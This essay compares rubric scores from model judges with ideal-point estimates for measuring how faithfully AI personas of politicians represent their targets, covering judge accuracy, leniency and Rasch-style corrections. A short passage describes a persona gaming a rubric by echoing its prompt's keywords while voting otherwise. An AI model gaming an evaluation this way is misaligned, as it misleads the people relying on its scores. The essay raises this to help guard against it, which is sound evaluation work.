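A group can also score every substantive vote, as the Institute for Legislative Analysis does in its annual index, according to The Washington Times (2026). This prevents the group from picking votes that suit it, but congressional leaders still choose what reaches the floor. A subject with ten votes also counts ten times as much as a subject with one. Someone writing a rubric for a persona can avoid this uneven weighting by grouping the criteria by subject and giving each subject a fixed share of the score.

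## Rubric scores for personas compared with ideal points

A rubric can cover a persona's reasons and tone as well as its choices, and researchers usually have another language model assign the scores. According to *Back in Style* (2026), model judges are still the main measure of persona fidelity in simulations of customers and other users with a task to complete.

### From criteria to a score

A rubric needs a list of criteria, a scale for marking each one, a judge, and a rule for combining the marks. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used a simple rubric in which a model judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style and on staying in character. The paper tested eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. All three ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they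 fell further when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they asked the characters about themselves. The replies drifted towards what the same models wrote with no persona. A test made of short, separate questions would miss these changes, so its scores could be too high for an agent that has to represent someone through a long negotiation.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built much more detailed rubrics. They were studying the values of AI agents, not personas, but the procedure would work for either. Each of their 4,335 tasks sets two values against each other, such as loyalty and fairness, and has a separate list of criteria for each value. Every criterion has a weight w and a description of the behaviour that earns a mark y of 2, 1 or 0. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score for a value is

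score = 100 × Σwy / 2Σw

Suppose a rubric for a senator's persona gives a weight of 3 to the importance of small businesses and a weight of 1 to tone. A persona with full marks for small businesses and none for tone scores 75, and a persona with the opposite marks scores 25. An IRT model estimates each item's weight from people's answers, but a rubric's author chooses the weights.

### Recognising a person and applying a criterion

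It seems reasonable to check that a judge can recognise the real person before trusting its score for a persona. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with dialogue from novels, screenplays and educational videos. The judge read two turns of a conversation and chose the second speaker from four or five candidates, each with a written profile. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

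The gap may be a little smaller than that. The benchmark kept only questions on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the correct answer at most 50% confidence, so the models would probably score higher on ordinary dialogue. The 20 volunteers also answered a different set of questions than the models did, drawn from those that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Some models, including Gemini, nearly always had the right speaker among their top two choices. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

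One mistake that is still worrying involves a scene from a Harry Potter novel in which Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and Ron replies, calling him Harry. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75% probability of being the speaker and Ron only 10%, because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. A judge that reasons this way could mark down a persona for departing from a stereotype even when the real person does too. If a conservative senator supports abortion rights, for example, that support is one of the main things the senator's persona should get right.

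Dong and colleagues got a much better result from their judge model. Three psychologists marked 100 records of agents' behaviour using the same rubrics as the model. Across 1,080 criteria, the model and the psychologists gave the same mark 91.8% of the time, and their overall scores for each value had a rank correlation of 0.91. In the most common disagreement, the model gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1, so its marks were slightly generous.

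These two results are compatible because the tasks are different. In PersonaEval, the judge has to work out what distinguishes Ron from Hermione. In Agent-ValueBench, the rubric describes what earns each mark, and the judge only has to find it in the record. Asking a model "How much does this sound like Senator Collins?" is closer to the PersonaEval task, and asking "Does the speaker mention the cost to small businesses?" is closer to the Agent-ValueBench task.

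Human and model judges can agree closely on marks even when the rubric's criteria misdescribe the target. If a rubric wrongly states that a senator opposes every tax rise, both will reward personas for the same mistake. A simple check is to have the judge mark the senator's own speeches alongside speeches by party colleagues, with all names removed. If the senator doesn't score clearly higher than the colleagues, the rubric isn't measuring fidelity to that senator.

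### Opposites and near misses

Judges appear much more accurate when the wrong answers are obviously wrong. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models to score how well a reply fitted a personality profile. In the easy test, the alternative was the opposite profile, such as low agreeableness instead of high, and GPT-5.4 scored the correct match higher 97% of the time. In the hard test, the correct match competed with two near misses, such as a reply written to show a different trait. GPT-5.4 ranked the correct match first 45% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random ranking.

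Llama 3.1 scored only 3.9% on the hard test. Bad ranking alone is unlikely to put a judge that far below chance, so it probably gave tied scores, which count as failures. Any coarse scale carries this risk, because it can't separate a target from a near miss when both get 4 out of 5.

Li and colleagues had more success when the judge considered three things separately: the reply's purpose, its treatment of the other person, and its style of language. They averaged the probabilities the judge gave to "matches the profile". With Qwen2.5 as the judge, accuracy on the hard test rose from 36.5% to 68.2%. Some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, since two probabilities are rarely equal. A measure based on comparing replies two at a time rose less, from 72% to 81%.

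In politics, the easy test is telling a liberal senator's persona from a conservative's. The hard test is telling whether a persona of Susan Collins resembles her or some other moderate Republican. Passing the easy test is poor evidence that a judge can pass the hard one.

Small differences between scores call for similar caution. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored how faithfully simulated conversations reproduced a real user's behaviour. The researchers agreed with the model about which of two simulations was better 80.5% of the time when the scores differed by one point, and 97.4% of the time when they differed by at least three. The test left out pairs with equal scores.

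An AI judge can also agree closely with people because both rate nearly everything highly. In *S²-MAS* (2026), six people gave 100 written personas based on survey records an average rating of 4.57 out of 5. Two AI judges came within one point of the human average in 94% of comparisons, but a judge that always gave 5 would often come that close too. The researchers then planted errors in the personas and checked whether the relevant rating fell by at least a point. When they left out information, one judge's rating fell that far in all 24 cases and the other's in only two. Anyone who uses a model judge could easily run a similar test, for example by reversing a senator's view on one issue and checking whether the score drops.

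### Good writing and missing evidence

Two problems are especially common when a judge gives one overall score to a conversation. *TRACE BENCH* (Kuaishou GameMind Lab, 2026) calls them criterion entanglement and evaluation blindness. Entanglement means that fluency, length or helpfulness affects a score that should measure fidelity. Li and colleagues likewise report that judges overrate fluent replies that are out of character.

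TRACE BENCH's overall score deliberately gives half its weight to language quality, variety and length. Of the 26 models it ranks, Qwen3.5-27B has the fourth-highest score for consistency with the role but comes twelfth overall, mainly because of the length of its replies. That weighting may be sensible for a role-playing app, but someone choosing an agent to vote on their behalf should look only at the consistency score.

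Evaluation blindness means giving a score for something that never came up. The lab examined 95 published role-play conversations, each 102 messages long, and found that the conversations tested only 74% of the points in the characters' profiles. A judge gave one conversation 99.5 out of 100 even though it touched on only five of the character's nine points.

Suppose a rubric has nine points, only five come up, and a persona satisfies all five. It scores 100 if the analyst leaves out the other four and 56 if they count as failures, and its true score could be anything in between. The marking sheet that Dong and colleagues gave their psychologists awards 0 when there is no observable evidence. That makes sense for measuring how strongly an agent displayed a value, but in a test of fidelity it would penalise a persona for points that never came up. An ideal point model leaves out unanswered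 items and gives a larger standard error. A rubric can do something similar if judges can mark a point "not shown" and the analyst counts how often they do.

TRACE BENCH has a second model play the user and steer the conversation towards points that haven't come up. With the same 95 characters, this covered 99.9% of the points within 65 messages. It also exposed 185 failures, compared with 24 in the original conversations. Seven people later labelled 600 of the benchmark's checklist items, and the majority agreed with the model's verdict on 93% of them.

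But the score depends on how hard the questioner pushes. When the lab gave the questioner lines of questioning that had exposed failures before, the 26 models' average consistency score fell from 85.0 to 76.5 under the same criteria. Comparing two personas' rubric scores is therefore fair only if both faced equally demanding questions, just as comparing two legislators' percentages is fair only if both faced similar votes.

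### Placing political texts on a scale

A judge can also estimate a position directly from a text. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) gave models one tweet or sentence at a time and asked them to place it on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The models could answer "NA" if the text wasn't political. Le Mens and Gallego then averaged the answers for each politician or document.

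They did this with 100 tweets from each of 98 US senators, and compared the averages with NOMINATE positions based on the senators' votes in the same Congress. They also placed individual tweets, 18 British party manifestos, and 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages, using ratings by experts or paid volunteers as the standard. The best models' positions had correlations above 0.90 with these benchmarks. For single tweets, the models' positions were about as accurate as the average of four or more human raters. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with people.

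This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of a model judge with an ideal point method, and it supports using open text to place personas. The models put the senators in nearly the correct order even though the prompt didn't explain what "left" and "right" meant. Party alone doesn't account for this, since Le Mens and Gallego also found high correlations within each party.

The result doesn't show that a model can judge fidelity. A judge may correctly place a text at the moderate end of the Republican Party but be unable to tell which moderate Republican wrote it, or whether the writer would support a particular bill. The texts in the study were also written by real politicians, whereas a persona might hold the target's position but express it more stridently, and the judge would then place it too far from the centre.

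The judge's scores also need to be converted to the roll-call scale before we can use them to calculate a gap D. We could base the conversion on real senators' scores and roll-call positions. Suppose senators whose tweets average 20 are at −0.4 on the roll-call scale, and those whose tweets average 80 are at 0.5. Each point of the judge's score then corresponds to 0.9/60 = 0.015 on the roll-call scale, so a persona whose tweets average 70 would be at −0.4 + 50 × 0.015 = 0.35. This again assumes that the persona expresses its views about as strongly as a senator with the same voting record.

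*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found this kind of scoring less dependable. It scored texts one by one on qualities such as fear of immigration. Different models produced very different distributions of scores, and models from the same family often agreed only moderately at best. Averaging the scores of 100 tweets removes much of a judge's random error, but it doesn't reduce any consistent bias.

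The judge shouldn't know whose persona it is reading. A judge that sees the name "Bernie Sanders" might score Sanders's reputation instead of the persona's text. Models can place politicians by name alone, and *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) points out that such placements are closer to measures of how people perceive a politician than of how the politician behaves.

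### Comparing the methods

No published study seems to have both estimated ideal points for a set of personas and scored the same personas against a rubric. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) has the closest design, but it measures personality. Each persona rates itself on 18 statements, chooses between options in 30 scenarios, and writes answers to 18 open questions. Each set of answers gives scores from 1 to 5 on the same six traits, and only the open answers need a model judge. A political version could replace the scenarios with roll-call votes and estimate each persona's position from its votes.

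Until someone does that, a comparison has to rely on how the methods work.

| | Ideal points | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | The overall position implied by a set of choices | How well a text meets written criteria |
| Data needed | Many people's answers to the same items | Criteria, texts, a judge, and some human marks to check it |
| Uncertainty | The model gives an interval | The analyst has to vary the texts, questions, criteria and judges |
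| Open text | Only after someone has coded it | Yes |
| Reasons | No | Yes, if the criteria cover them |
| Intensity | Only partly, from graded answers | Yes, if the criteria cover it |
| Comparability | Between any people or personas linked by shared items or anchors | Usually only between personas with the same target, rubric, judge and questions |
| Easiest way to get a good result without being faithful | Follow the party line, or make errors in opposite directions | Write fluently and repeat the description in the prompt |

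Intensity matters most when an agent can bargain. Two senators may cast the same vote against a bill, one with mild regret and the other willing to bring down the whole budget over it. An agent that confused the two could trade away what its target cares about most. A rubric criterion such as "treats this issue as non-negotiable" would detect the mistake.

Repeating a rubric test shows whether the judge is consistent, but not whether its marks rest on an accurate view of the senator. When Dong and colleagues ran their judge five times on the same records, it gave the same mark every time on 94.8% of criteria.

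Rubric scores are probably easier to game than ideal points. If a persona's prompt describes its target as a champion of small business, and the rubric's author worked from the same description, a persona that opens every answer with "As a champion of small business" could score well even if it voted for every new regulation. Dong and colleagues anticipated a similar problem and instructed their judge to treat keywords as weak evidence and to give the most weight to what the agent did. In a political test, the judge could compare the persona's explanations with its votes and give no credit for a reason that the vote contradicts.

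### The five-vote example with a rubric

In the five-vote example, Persona A agreed with the target more often, but Persona B had the same estimated position as the target. Suppose both personas also explain their votes, and a judge marks the explanations from 0 to 2 on four equally weighted criteria. These marks are invented.

| Criterion | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the target's reasons | 2 | 1 |
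| Ranks the issues as the target does | 1 | 1 |
| Is as firm or as hesitant as the target | 1 | 1 |
| Sounds like the target | 0 | 2 |

Persona A gets 4 of the 8 available marks and Persona B gets 5.

| Measure | Persona A | Persona B | Closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 60% | A |
| Gap D | 1.0 | 0.0 | B |
| Rubric score | 50 | 63 | B |
| Rubric score without the last criterion | 67 | 50 | A |

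Persona B does better on both the gap and the full rubric, but neither result supports the other. B's gap is zero because two wrong votes cancel out, and its rubric score is higher because it imitates the target's voice. Leaving out the voice criterion reverses the rubric ranking.

B's lead on the rubric is also only one mark. In Agent-ValueBench, the most common disagreement was that the judge gave a 2 where a person gave a 1. If that happened here, the two personas are really tied.

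### Including the judge in the model

Rubric scores also depend on how strict the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked the same 977 Brazilian school essays on a 1,000-point scale. The strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. The models' correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a correlation would not reveal the difference in strictness. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted the marks by as much as 133 points. A developer who updated the judge between two tests could easily mistake such a shift for a change in the persona.

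Many-facet Rasch measurement, a method for dealing with strict and lenient examiners, adds the judge to an IRT model. The log-odds of a judge giving a mark of k instead of k − 1 are

log(P(k)/P(k − 1)) = q − d − s − tₖ

Here q is the quality of the text, d the difficulty of the criterion, s the severity of the judge, and tₖ the extra difficulty of reaching mark k. If each criterion is simply met or not met, the threshold t can be absorbed into d, and the model becomes

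P(met) = logistic(q − d − s)

This is the logistic model for votes with every discrimination set to 1 and a term added for the judge. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) makes the parallel explicit by treating documents as respondents and rubric criteria as items. In the graded model used by *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge has a quality threshold for giving each mark, much as a vote has a cutpoint.

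Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge both score Persona A, but only the lenient judge scores Persona B. The table shows the share of equally difficult criteria that each judge considers met.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Average of available marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 50% | 82% | 66% |
| Persona B | – | 73% | 73% |

Persona B has the higher average, but the only judge who marked both personas preferred Persona A. In log-odds, Persona A scores 0 from the strict judge and 1.5 from the lenient one, so the judges differ by 1.5. Persona B's 73% from the lenient judge is 1.0 in log-odds, which would be −0.5, or 38%, from the strict judge. This puts Persona A ahead by 0.5. Both judges marked Persona A's texts, so these texts link the judges as bridging items link two groups of voters. *Dual Optimal* (2026) has already applied a model of this kind to persona rubrics with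 several judges, because raw scores mix the quality of a response with the judge's severity and the difficulty of the rubric and question.

The correction works only if a judge is equally strict with everyone. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested this with nine models that rated social media comments for signs of hate speech. It used something like a fixed-item design, holding the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings. All nine models saw signs of hatefulness more readily than the median person. But a model's severity also depended on which group a comment was about, and it differed significantly from the model's usual level in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. For example, every model was more inclined to give high ratings to comments about Muslims than its usual severity would predict.

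A judge of political personas might likewise be stricter with conservatives than with liberals. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses three model judges to place answers on a left-right scale and analyses only the changes between conditions, assuming that the judges' bias stays about the same. That assumption is reasonable when the answers are similar but riskier in a comparison of a socialist persona with a libertarian one, so the analyst should estimate the judges' severity separately for each kind of persona.

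Combining rubric marks with votes requires some care, because q and θ usually mean different things. If the criteria ask whether a text sounds like the target, q measures fidelity, and a vote can't be an item on that scale. The criteria have to concern position instead, for example whether the writer argues for lower taxes. A judge's verdict can then be an item with its own severity:

P(judge says yes) = logistic(β(θ − c) − s)

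A vote follows the same formula without s, so the analyst can estimate one θ from a persona's votes and writings together. Severity has the same effect as yes-bias with the sign reversed. If β is 2, a judge with s = −1 is too ready to call texts conservative and makes every text look 0.5 too conservative. When the same judge also reads the target's speeches, the error affects both positions and cancels out of the gap D. But if people coded the target's speeches and the model coded the persona's, a perfectly faithful persona would appear 0.5 too far to the right.

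The error won't fully cancel if the judge treats machine-written text differently from human writing, and Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that models favour text from their own family. People should therefore mark a sample of both kinds of text, so that the judge's scores can be corrected. The sample needn't be large, since Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that such a correction could remove.

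The analyst should also check whether a persona's votes and texts give the same position when scaled separately. A persona may write like a moderate and vote like a party loyalist. Real senators do this too, so the difference between their speeches and votes shows how much mismatch to expect from a faithful persona.
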